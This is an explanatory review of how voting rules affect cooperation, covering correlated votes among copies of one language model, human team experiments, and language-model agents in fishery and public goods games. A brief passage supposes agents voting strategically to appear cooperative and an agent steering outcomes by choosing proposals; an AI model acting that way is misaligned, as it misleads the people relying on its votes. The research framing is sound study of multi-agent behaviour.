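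*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves that if one calculates the probability of adoption for every threshold from one vote to all n, the average of these probabilities is exactly the average member's p. For the three voters with p = 0.7, the probabilities are 0.973, 0.784 and 0.343, which average 0.7. If two members vote yes, for example, the proposal passes under two of the three thresholds, those requiring one or two votes. Some thresholds can therefore make a team more cooperative than its average member only if others make it less so.

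In Li and Hai's model, a proposal should need more votes to pass when wrongly accepting it would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. By that reasoning, if an unnecessary catch limit would lose a fishery a little income but overfishing could destroy the stock, the team managing the fishery should require more votes to raise the catch than to lower it.

### When copies of one model vote alike

These calculations assume that the members vote independently, which may be far from true for copies of one language model. Suppose a model votes for restraint 70 per cent of the time across many situations. It might vote for restraint with probability 0.7 in each situation, in which case three copies would often disagree. Or it might always vote for restraint in seven situations out of ten and never in the other three, in which case three copies would always agree and the team would behave exactly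 like a single copy.

A simple model covers the cases in between. With probability s, all members share one draw and cast the same vote, which is for restraint with probability p. Otherwise they vote independently. If f(p) is the probability of restraint with independent votes under a given rule, the overall probability is

s × p + (1 − s) × f(p).

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the result for majority rule is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.742.

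| Rule for three voters, p = 0.7 | Independent votes (s = 0) | Half shared (s = 0.5) | Identical votes (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.784 | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| All must agree to adopt restraint | 0.343 | 0.522 | 0.700 |
| All must agree to abandon restraint | 0.973 | 0.837 | 0.700 |

Shared votes pull every result towards p. They weaken the amplifying effect of a majority but make unanimity easier to reach. A larger team doesn't remove the effect. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.7, even a very large team voting by majority chooses restraint at most 85 per cent of the time, because half of all decisions come from a single shared draw. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a similar limit for voters whose errors have a common cause.

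The exact numbers depend on what makes the votes correlated. In the older model that Karge analyses, each voter independently copies an opinion leader with probability π. Two voters both copy the leader with probability π², which is also the correlation between their votes if the leader is as likely to be right as they are. In the shared-draw model, the correlation is s. With p = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5 in both models, the opinion-leader model gives 0.717 for majority rule and 0.534 when adoption requires every vote. The shared-draw model gives 0.742 and 0.522.

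There is good evidence that language models' judgements are correlated, though it comes from tasks with known answers. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. They estimated correlations between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind the votes. For repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and taking the majority of three samples hardly improved the decisions. For pairs of freely downloadable models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. Hidden scores usually correlate more strongly than the yes-or-no votes they produce, so these figures are not direct estimates of s.

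Mixing models helps only partly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, according to the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). On these items, the panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent.

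The same correlations may not hold in a social dilemma, where agents may have different instructions, histories or payoffs. But if an experimenter builds a team from copies of one model and gives them all the same prompt, s could be close to 1. The calculated difference between majority and unanimity is then almost zero. Any larger difference in the experiment must come from something else, such as discussion or the agents' response to being told the rule. If the experiment finds no difference, the rule could still matter for a team whose members disagree more often.

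### What the calculations leave out

The calculations assume that discussion does not change any member's vote. In the three-person groups described earlier, however, discussion often overturned an initial majority for cooperating but rarely overturned one for competing.

The rule can also change p itself, because members may vote strategically. If adoption requires every vote, a member who expects someone else to vote no can support restraint and appear cooperative with little risk that the team will adopt it. When ballots continue until everyone agrees, a member may hold out for its favourite amount instead of voting afresh each time, and the figure of 0.927 no longer applies. Members can vote only on what reaches the ballot, so an agent that chooses the proposals can affect the outcome before anyone votes.

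## What have majority and unanimity rules done in groups of people?

Two experiments compared individuals, majority teams and unanimity teams in a social dilemma, with different results. In Sauermann and Glassmann's public goods game, majority teams contributed about as much as individuals, while unanimity teams contributed less. *The tragedy of the commons revisited* (Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans, 2009) used a common pool instead, and found that majority teams did worse than individuals, while unanimity teams did better at first and then became more competitive. Unanimity teams started well and declined in both experiments, so the results differ most clearly for majority teams.

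### Contributions under each rule

Sauermann and Glassmann recruited 344 students in Cologne to play a 15-round game in populations of four players. Each player was either one student or a team of three that decided by majority or unanimity rule. Each player received 20 points per round, and every point put in the common pot returned 0.5 points to each of the four players. Fifty-six students played as individuals in 14 populations, 144 played in majority teams in 12 populations, and 144 played in unanimity teams in another 12. Populations and teams kept the same members throughout.

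Teammates sat in separate cubicles and could communicate only by voting. They voted repeatedly until two or all three of them, depending on the voting rule, entered the same number. The researchers ruled out conversation because it might affect people's willingness to cooperate, apart from any effect of the voting rule.

| | Individuals | Majority teams | Unanimity teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first round | 14.11 | 16.73 | 16.40 |
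| Average contribution, rounds 1 to 12 | 14.66 | 14.33 | 11.48 |
| Average contribution, all 15 rounds | 13.19 | 12.79 | 10.41 |
| Decisions to contribute all 20 points | 49% | 40% | 25% |
| Average ballots per decision | – | 1.73 | 5.69 |
| Decisions reached on the first ballot | – | 66% | 15% |

Both kinds of team contributed more than individuals at first. Majority teams then settled at about three-quarters of their endowment, close to what individuals contributed, while the contributions of unanimity teams fell quickly. Contributions dropped in all three conditions near the end, as they usually do when players have little future cooperation left to protect, so the researchers also analyzed the first twelve rounds separately.

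The evidence that unanimity teams contributed less is weaker than Sauermann and Glassmann suggest by calling the difference significant. The difference from individuals has a p-value of 0.080 over all fifteen rounds and 0.054 over the first twelve. A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the conditions did not differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The difference between the two kinds of team, which bears most directly on the voting rule, has p-values of 0.133 and 0.089 over the same periods. Each population counts as a single observation because its players influence one another, so there are only 12 or 14 observations per condition.

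The experiment had so few observations that it could have missed a moderate difference between majority teams and individuals. But Kamei and Tabero's teams, which also followed the median member, matched individuals when nobody could punish.

The session dates are another reason for caution. In an early draft, *Behavioral Differences between Collective and Individual Players in the Public Goods Game* (2008), Sauermann and Glassmann report that all 56 individuals and eight of the majority populations played on 24 and 25 November 2008. The draft includes no unanimity teams, so those teams probably played later, and chance differences between the students who came on different days could have contributed to the gap.

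### Answerability or stubbornness

Sauermann and Glassmann compare two opposing predictions. The first assumes that people behave more selfishly in groups because they can escape blame. A member of a majority team can always claim that the other two outvoted her, whereas every member of a unanimity team must vote for what the team does. If accountability makes people less selfish, individuals should contribute most, unanimity teams less and majority teams least.

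The researchers favour the second prediction, that majority teams should contribute about as much as individuals and unanimity teams should contribute less. In personality research, agreeableness is one of five basic dimensions and covers both cooperativeness and readiness to yield in a conflict, so selfish people tend to be stubborn as well. In a majority team, a selfish member gains nothing by being stubborn, because the other two can agree without her. In a unanimity team, they need her vote and may give in to get it.

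The averages fit the second prediction, but answerability could have had little effect in this experiment. Participants never learned who their teammates were, and the other teams saw only the number a team had chosen, so a member who backed a selfish decision did not have to answer for it afterwards. The effect of answerability also depends on whom people answer to. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Wildschut and colleagues, group members competed more when they expected to discuss their choices with their own side.

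The researchers looked for stubbornness by examining how teams got from the first ballot of a round to the final decision. They treated each member's first vote as the contribution that member wanted, and estimated how much the team's final contribution changed with the lowest, middle and highest of the three first votes. They left out decisions that teams reached on the first ballot.

| Change in the team's contribution for each extra point in | Majority teams | Unanimity teams |
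|---|---|---|
| the lowest first vote | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| the middle first vote | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| the highest first vote | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.13 (weakly significant) |

In majority teams, only the middle vote had a statistically clear influence. The rule did not favour either higher or lower contributions. Two members overruled the third in 583 of the 720 majority decisions. The overruled member wanted to contribute more in 266 cases and less in 317, a difference that could easily be chance. In unanimity teams, the lowest vote had more than twice the influence of the highest.

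The two rules differ most when one member disagrees with two who already agree. Suppose the first votes in the fifth round are 0, 20 and 20. A majority team contributes 20 at once, but the equation the researchers fitted to the unanimity teams gives about 15.4. If the votes are 0, 0 and 20, a majority team contributes nothing, and the equation gives about 2.5 for a unanimity team. A veto therefore lets a lone free-rider lower the team's contribution by about 4.6 points, but lets a lone contributor raise it by only about 2.5.

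Sauermann and Glassmann conclude that the low voters were more stubborn. But they did not measure stubbornness separately, and the votes could have other explanations.

One possible explanation for why the low voter prevailed is that generous members changed their minds. In public goods experiments, conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, usually far outnumber people who free-ride whatever the others do. A conditional cooperator who sees a teammate vote for 0, or another team contribute little, may no longer want to contribute 20. A free-rider has no comparable reason to vote for a higher contribution. The low voter would then prevail even if all three members were equally stubborn.

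First votes may also be bargaining positions. A member of a unanimity team who wants to contribute 10 might open with 5, expecting the others to raise it, so the lowest first vote would reflect tactics as well as selfishness. The researchers found that the ranking of members was stable over the 15 rounds in 69 of the 96 teams, which suggests that some people were consistently less cooperative than their teammates. But a person can prefer low contributions in every round and still readily agree to higher ones.

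Members of unanimity teams had a veto from the start, yet in the first round these teams contributed almost as much as majority teams. This is hard to explain with a simple version of the stubbornness account. Perhaps few members wanted low contributions until they had seen what the other teams did.

Players' behavior after each round fits this possibility. When the lowest contribution in a population was 10 points higher, unanimity teams contributed about 4.5 points more in the next round, and individuals about 3.3 more. When the highest contribution was 10 points higher, individuals contributed about 3.2 points more, but unanimity teams showed no clear response. A single low contribution could therefore discourage unanimity teams, while a single high one did little to encourage them. Majority teams also responded only weakly to high contributions, so this pattern cannot explain the whole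 difference between the rules.

### A pool that can run out

Gillet and colleagues had individuals and teams of three harvest a resource over several periods. Players harvested without rivals in one part of the experiment and from a common pool in the other. The first part measured how well players planned, so the researchers could separate bad planning from competitiveness.

Without rivals, teams planned better than individuals under both voting rules, according to Sauermann and Glassmann's summary of the experiment. In the shared pool, majority teams were more competitive than individuals and used up the resource faster. Their losses from competing outweighed their gains from better planning, so their overall result was less efficient. Unanimity teams used the shared pool more efficiently than individuals at first, but they rapidly became more competitive as they repeated the game.

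This order of results is closer to the answerability prediction than the Cologne results are, at least in the early rounds, but it does not establish that answerability was the cause. A veto could also have protected a patient member who wanted to leave more of the resource for later. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need to vary who could observe the members' votes.

Gillet and colleagues attribute the majority teams' poor result to median voters who departed from their original preferences in early periods, when the pool was shrinking. But in Cologne, Sauermann and Glassmann report in their draft, the final contribution equalled the median first vote in 376 of 480 majority decisions. Both results are consistent with Black's theorem, which identifies the member whose preference prevails but does not imply that this preference stays the same.

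The two games also give the median member different incentives to cooperate. In the public goods game, every player receives 20 new points each round regardless of earlier rounds, and a team disappointed by the others can contribute less next time. In a common pool, whatever a team leaves for later may go to a rival, so a median voter who sees the pool shrinking may side with the teammate who wants to harvest more now, even if she would have preferred restraint had the other players shown it.

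Planning matters less in the public goods game, which is one reason Sauermann and Glassmann chose it. A decision in one round does not change how much is available in the next, so players are less likely to contribute the wrong amount because they misjudged the future. Teams therefore had little to gain from planning better. Teams had an advantage when they managed a resource alone, which may have helped unanimity teams in the early rounds of the shared pool, but this advantage had no real equivalent in the Cologne experiment.

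The two experiments agree more about unanimity than their overall results suggest. In the first round in Cologne, unanimity teams contributed 16.40 points and individuals 14.11, although this difference, too, was only weakly significant. Over the whole game, individuals contributed more. Gillet and colleagues likewise found that unanimity teams started well but declined rapidly. In either game, the number of rounds could therefore determine whether a researcher concludes that unanimity makes teams more or less cooperative than individuals.

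A default and the chance to talk can also change the result. The Cologne teams had no default and could not talk. A selfish member's veto could be stronger or weaker in a team that had both.

### When teammates can talk

The dictator game experiment by Luhan and colleagues gives better evidence that selfish members can dominate a team that must agree. Participants decided how much to give first alone and later in teams of three, so the researchers knew who was most selfish without inferring it from team votes. The most selfish member had the greatest influence on how much the team gave.

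The teammates discussed the decision in an online chat. They had ten minutes to agree, and all three earned nothing if they failed, according to a draft by Sauermann and Glassmann. Luhan and colleagues read the chat records and found that some teams had chosen to follow the majority or to compromise. These informal rules made no significant difference to how much teams gave.

Sauermann and Glassmann do not accept this as evidence that voting rules are unimportant. A team that agreed to follow its majority could not enforce the agreement, since an outvoted member could still enter a different amount and cost everyone their earnings. Nobody did so, but the majority may have made concessions because they knew an outvoted member could. The experiment therefore compares ways of reaching agreement when everyone has a veto. It cannot show what the same teams would have done if two members could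 have overruled the third.

A veto does not always favour the more selfish member. In Cason and Mui's two-person teams, where majority and unanimity rules both give each member a veto, the more generous member tended to prevail. The opposite should have happened if selfish people were reliably more stubborn and stubbornness decided the outcome.

The form of communication may explain some of these differences. Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter studied a gift-exchange game, in which one player pays another, who then chooses how much costly effort to make in return. In one condition, teammates communicated anonymously through a computer network and had to decide unanimously. Sauermann and Glassmann report that these teams paid less and made less effort than individuals. Teams that met face to face paid more and made more effort than individuals.

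People may be more reluctant to argue for exploiting someone when their teammates can see who is speaking. The Cologne experiment excluded that kind of accountability. But face-to-face discussion also makes it easier for people to persuade one another, build trust and settle disagreements, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered. Comparing an anonymous unanimity team with an individual does not isolate the effect of the voting rule either, because the number of decision makers also changes.

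Discussion can also make the formal rule irrelevant. In an experiment by Alan Blinder and John Morgan, teams met face to face to solve a problem with a correct answer, under either majority or unanimity rule. According to Sauermann and Glassmann, differences between the two kinds of team disappeared because majority decisions soon became unanimous. Kamei and Tabero's teams also usually agreed after a short chat, which suggests that the same can happen in a social dilemma.

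### The cost of reaching agreement

Unanimity usually makes decisions slower. In Cologne, unanimity teams needed more than three times as many ballots as majority teams, and their sessions lasted about 70 minutes instead of 60. Glassmann and Sauermann used these results to challenge Buchanan and Tullock's view that requiring more people to agree produces better decisions but takes more time and effort. The dates and numbers of participants match the team sessions in the later paper, so the two papers apparently analyse the same experiment and are not independent evidence.

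The researchers measured welfare by players' earnings. In this game, average earnings per player are 20 points plus the average contribution. Majority teams therefore earned about 32.8 points per round, while unanimity teams were slower and earned 30.4, or 7 per cent less.

Glassmann and Sauermann set out only to provide a counterexample to a general trade-off between good decisions and quick ones, and this is one. It tests the case for a veto less directly. Buchanan and Tullock were concerned that a majority could impose costs on a minority, but teammates in Cologne always earned the same amount, so no majority could gain at a teammate's expense. When a team contributed little, the people who lost were mainly in the other three teams, and they had no vote in its decision.

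Glassmann and Sauermann also ran the majority condition with teams of five and found no decline in cooperation compared with teams of three. They caution that larger teams may reach decisions differently. This result does not cover larger teams under unanimity, where a single free-rider would block more people.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, measured how much money groups lost to delay in a game where members did have conflicting interests. They had 101 students at Oxford divide a sum of money in groups of three or seven. Everyone proposed a division and voted on all the proposals. The computer then picked one proposal at random and counted its votes. If it failed, the sum was halved and the group tried again. Bargaining ended once less than £2 remained.

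In the standard theoretical solution for selfish players, the first proposal always passes. If a three-person group rejects a proposal, half the sum remains, and each member can expect a third of that half on average, or about 17 per cent of the original sum. A proposer therefore needs to offer 17 per cent to one other member under majority rule and to both others under unanimity. Real groups often failed to agree because many people rejected offers below an equal share.

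| First proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity rule | 74% | 67% |

Every failure halved the money, so first-round failures alone cost groups of three an average of 6 per cent of the original sum under majority rule and 13 per cent under unanimity. Groups of seven lost more under both rules, and their proposers demanded more for themselves, relative to an equal share, than proposers in groups of three.

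Pass rates differ much less between the two rules than they would if people made and judged proposals the same way under both. Suppose that in a group of three, the proposer always votes for her own proposal and the other two members decide independently. A pass rate of 88 per cent under majority rule then means that each of those two accepts about 65 per cent of the time, so only 43 per cent of the same proposals would pass under unanimity. The actual pass rate under unanimity was 74 per cent. Proposers who need everyone's vote have to offer everyone something, whereas under majority rule they can leave one person out and still succeed.

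Miller and Vanberg also describe how unanimity can give people a reason to be stubborn. A member with a reputation for rejecting offers may get a larger share, because the group cannot proceed without her. Under majority rule, the others can leave her out and make a deal with someone easier to please. In an earlier experiment with groups of three, Miller and Vanberg found that individuals were more likely to reject offers under unanimity. Personality alone cannot explain the increase, since the same kinds of people took part under both rules.

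This incentive could have been even stronger in Cologne, where teammates stayed together for 15 rounds and refusing to yield early might have made later rounds easier. That would help explain why unanimity teams needed so many ballots. But it does not explain why low voters had more influence, because generous members had the same incentive to hold out for a high contribution as selfish members had to hold out for a low one.

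## How well do language-model agents share a resource when each decides for itself?

Language-model agents that each decide for themselves sometimes empty a shared lake of fish in the first month and sometimes preserve the stock for a year. The outcome depends partly on the model, but the same model can also contribute almost every time in one public goods game and free-ride most of the time in another. Agents decided individually in all these experiments, so the results cannot show the effect of deciding as a team, but they do provide a baseline for comparison with teams.

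### A month in the fishery

Each month in GovSim has three steps. First, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, up to everything in the lake. The simulation carries out all five choices at once and reveals them. The agents then talk freely and can propose limits or question someone who took too much. Finally, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The agents can destroy the fishery in the first harvest, which comes before any discussion.

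The agents can take half the current stock without shrinking it, because the other half doubles. In a full lake that is 10 tons each, but in a lake of 80 tons it is 8. If the agents overfish once, so that the lake regrows to only 80 tons, and then go back to taking 10 tons each, they will still empty it. The stock falls to 30 tons and regrows to 60, then falls to 10 and regrows to 20, and the next harvest takes everything.

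Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. They built two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a shared pasture and one about factories that pollute a river. Five copies of a model shared each resource, and each model played each scenario five times. The researchers tested fifteen models in 2024. Of the thirteen in their main results, only five ever sustained a resource for twelve months, and none did so in every run.

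| Model | Runs that lasted twelve months (of 15) | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight others | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20.0 to 24.0 |

Agents that take 10 units a month finish with 120 each. With four of the models at the bottom of the table, agents finished every run with exactly 20 each, so they used up all 100 units at once. Developers have long since replaced all of these models, so the results are now historical.

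The researchers also ran the simulation without discussion for the four models that had succeeded in more than a tenth of their runs. Agents took more than the sustainable amount about 22 per cent more often. When agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on limits at or below that amount. They mostly negotiated or shared information, and only about 1 per cent of what they said was excuses or punishment. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting agents to agree on a limit, with little need for threats.

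Such agreements could break down when a new agent joined. In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had no information about the earlier months and had instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average total per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

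### Bad arithmetic or lack of restraint

A fishery can collapse because the agents cannot work out how much they can safely take, or because they know and take more anyway. Piatti and colleagues gave the models four tests of 150 problems each to find out which skills correlated with success.

| Skill | Share of the variation in survival time that it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Understanding the rules of the simulation | 69% |
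| Choosing a sustainable harvest without interacting with a group | 92% |
| Calculating the limit when told that everyone takes the same amount | 76% |
| Calculating the limit from its own beliefs about the others | 82% |

These strong correlations fit the idea that weak models fail because they reason badly about the resource. But larger models are better at most things, so almost any difficult test might have predicted survival. The test that best predicted it also measures more than arithmetic, since a model that knows the limit can still choose to exceed it. No model chose a sustainable harvest on that test more than 30 per cent of the time. Some of the same models preserved the resource in groups that could talk, so they evidently did better once someone had proposed a limit.

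A further experiment comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory that said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based it on universalization, the idea in moral philosophy that one should judge an action by what would happen if everybody did it. Resources lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's total rose by 29 units. However, the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which the simulation had already calculated, so an agent could benefit from the sentence without doing any moral reasoning or arithmetic.

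Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and added newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Without the extra sentence, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for twelve months in every run. With the other nine models, it lasted two months at most. The tests were small, with three runs for each of the original models, but they matched the earlier results on which models succeeded.

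| Model | Months survived without the sentence | Months survived with it | Catch per agent without it | Catch per agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 120.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 29.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 27.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.3 | 115.9 |

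The catches suggest that the sentence worked largely by telling agents the limit. GPT-4o agents had not been overfishing, yet each caught about 45 tons more with the sentence. A reminder to think about the others should have made them take less, if it had any effect, whereas knowing the limit would show an overcautious agent that it could safely take more.

A missing calculation seems to explain GPT-4o-mini's failure better than greed does. Without the sentence stating the limit, each agent took exactly 20 tons in the first month. They had divided the whole lake into five equal parts, which left no fish to reproduce. Once they knew the limit, they took 10 tons each every month. With the Llama-2 models, the fish stock collapsed even when the agents were told the limit, and the experiment does not show whether they misunderstood it or ignored it.

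Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Curvo and colleagues also tested the agents on a game in which housemates must clear away rubbish before it makes their house unlivable, which they intended to have the same mathematical structure as the fishery. Eight of eleven models lasted twelve months in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The researchers suggest that the models, like people, may try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Agents also discussed taking turns with the rubbish, which they never did with the fish. Advice about sharing chores is presumably common in models' training text, so an agent may be able to recall a suitable arrangement without calculating one.

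The agents could correct one another if the lake lasted long enough. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much in the first month and then agreed to a limit of 10 tons. The lake lasted twelve months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, it lasted that long in one run out of three, and with three or four, it never did. Persuasion came too late in those groups because too many agents had overfished before the first discussion. The outcome also depended on which model did the persuading. One GPT-4o-mini agent fishing with four GPT-4-turbo agents ended the fishery within about four months, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents never failed.

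### Do models that reason more give less?

Better reasoning seems to help agents preserve a fishery, but it may make them less cooperative in a public goods game, where a selfish agent has less reason to restrain itself. Two studies from 2025 tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a seven-player game in which they gave the agents no goal and did not let them communicate. Every reasoning model contributed less than every ordinary model. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

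| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
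| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

The o3-mini model has a setting for how much it reasons, and it contributed more at the higher settings. This does not fit a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation. The trend is tentative, because the researchers could afford only one run at high effort and one with o1-preview, compared with five for the other models.

Different behaviour can also produce similar averages. Groups of o1-mini agents moved towards contributing nothing, while o3-mini agents at low and medium reasoning effort kept giving about half their tokens whatever happened. Giving half looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation, since in a single round a purely selfish agent would give nothing and a fully cooperative one would give everything.

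Models from different developers differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones from the same developer. In their one-round public goods game, each of four players either contributed their whole endowment or kept it. The pot was doubled and split equally, so each contributed point returned half a point to every player. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

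| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 23% | DeepSeek-R1: 0% |

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an ordinary model, reason through fifteen steps before deciding. Its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent, and most of the fall had occurred by five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. These results are better evidence about reasoning than a comparison of two models, because the model stayed the same. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last of five was partly about ensuring self-interest. The procedure may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as how carefully it reasoned.

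Li and Shirado also mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four that played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents by free-riding on them. The two models' contributions converged over time, mostly because the GPT-4o agents contributed less, though the o1 agents also contributed more. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from about 58 per cent to below 50 per cent.

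### Newer models free-ride with or without reasoning

By 2026, the difference between reasoning and ordinary models had disappeared in at least one set of games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, on four social dilemmas, among them the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When the agents played a single round, the newer models almost always chose the selfish option, even Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and an ordinary model from the Qwen3 family. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train ordinary models partly on text produced by reasoning models.

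The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, an agent can do that only by free-riding. The result therefore shows that newer models can identify the selfish choice and act on it when asked, but not that they would free-ride if given a different goal or none.

GPT-4o's results in the two studies show how much such details can matter. It contributed 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game but only about 20 per cent of the time in CoopEval's, although in both games a contributed point returned half a point to the player who gave it. CoopEval's game had three players instead of four, so a contribution did somewhat less for the group. But Tewolde and colleagues also told GPT-4o to reason before deciding, and in Li and Shirado's experiment reasoning alone had reduced its cooperation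 to 33 per cent. Reasoning and the instruction to maximise its own points could together account for most of the difference.

The same selfish instructions led to much more cooperation when the researchers changed the game. They tried four kinds of change:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and can see what everyone did in the last three rounds.
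- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and can see how those partners behaved earlier. In a fuller version, they can also see how their partners' previous partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, according to a published plan that depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

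The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and chose among them by vote. In the table, a score of 0 means players earned what they would if everyone behaved selfishly, and 1 means what they would if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

| Change to the game | Average score | Score after selection |
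|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simpler version | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, selfish players could sustain full cooperation under all of these except the simpler reputation system, for which the researchers prove a slightly weaker result. The agents, however, did much better under some than others. They usually explained their cooperation by pointing to their own payoffs, as one would expect from their instructions. A selfish agent that expects retaliation may therefore restrain itself without caring about the group.

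The agents did not always follow these incentives. A selfish player has less reason to protect its reputation when a game is less likely to continue, but in a further experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when the chance of another round was lower. With repetition, raising that chance from 70 to 90 per cent made little difference. The agents responded more reliably to a change in the kind of game than to a change in its numerical settings.

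### Strategies for hundreds of agents

All these groups were small, partly because asking a model for every decision is expensive. Willis and colleagues avoided this cost by asking each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a computer program, which can play thousands of games without querying the model again. The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in a public goods game, a game about averting a disaster and a common-pool game. Each game lasted 20 rounds. The players could not talk and saw only how many had cooperated in the previous round.

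For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies under a "collective" instruction and 512 under a "selfish" one. The researchers used four synonyms for each instruction, such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic", so that the results would not depend on one word. They calculated how often each public goods strategy cooperated across every possible history of the other players' choices in a short game. In this game, the instruction usually affected cooperation more than the choice of model did. Claude's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time under the collective instruction and 8 per cent under the selfish one, compared with 67 and 9 per cent for GPT's and 39 and 14 per cent for Gemini's.

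When the researchers mixed a model's selfish and collective strategies, results usually worsened as the selfish share grew. In the public goods game, Claude and GPT groups did much worse once the share of players following collective strategies fell to about 40 per cent. Gemini groups still did well when every player was selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies often cooperated until the last round. No model was best in every setting. Gemini did well in the four-player common-pool game whatever the mixture, but with 64 players even an entirely collective group achieved only about half of the possible welfare.

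Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of a user who had earned more. They repeatedly placed the users' agents in groups of either 4 or 64. The table shows where the final total payoff fell between the worst possible (0%) and the best possible (100%), and the share of users who still gave the collective instruction.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
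|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies spread furthest in the first two games, reaching 65 per cent of users in the first and 80 per cent in the second. Claude's selfish strategies led in the common-pool game with 38 per cent. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies had 84 per cent of users in that game, split almost equally between the two instructions.

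Small groups can protect cooperation because chance places some cooperators only with each other. If half of the users give the collective instruction, about one in sixteen groups of four will contain only their agents. If such groups prosper, other users may copy them. A group of 64 will almost never contain only collective agents, so cooperators in large groups almost always share their gains with selfish players. The selfish players keep more for themselves and therefore attract more imitators.

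Part of the effect in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. The researchers doubled the pot regardless of group size, so each contributed point returned 0.5 points to its contributor in a group of 4 but about 0.03 in a group of 64.

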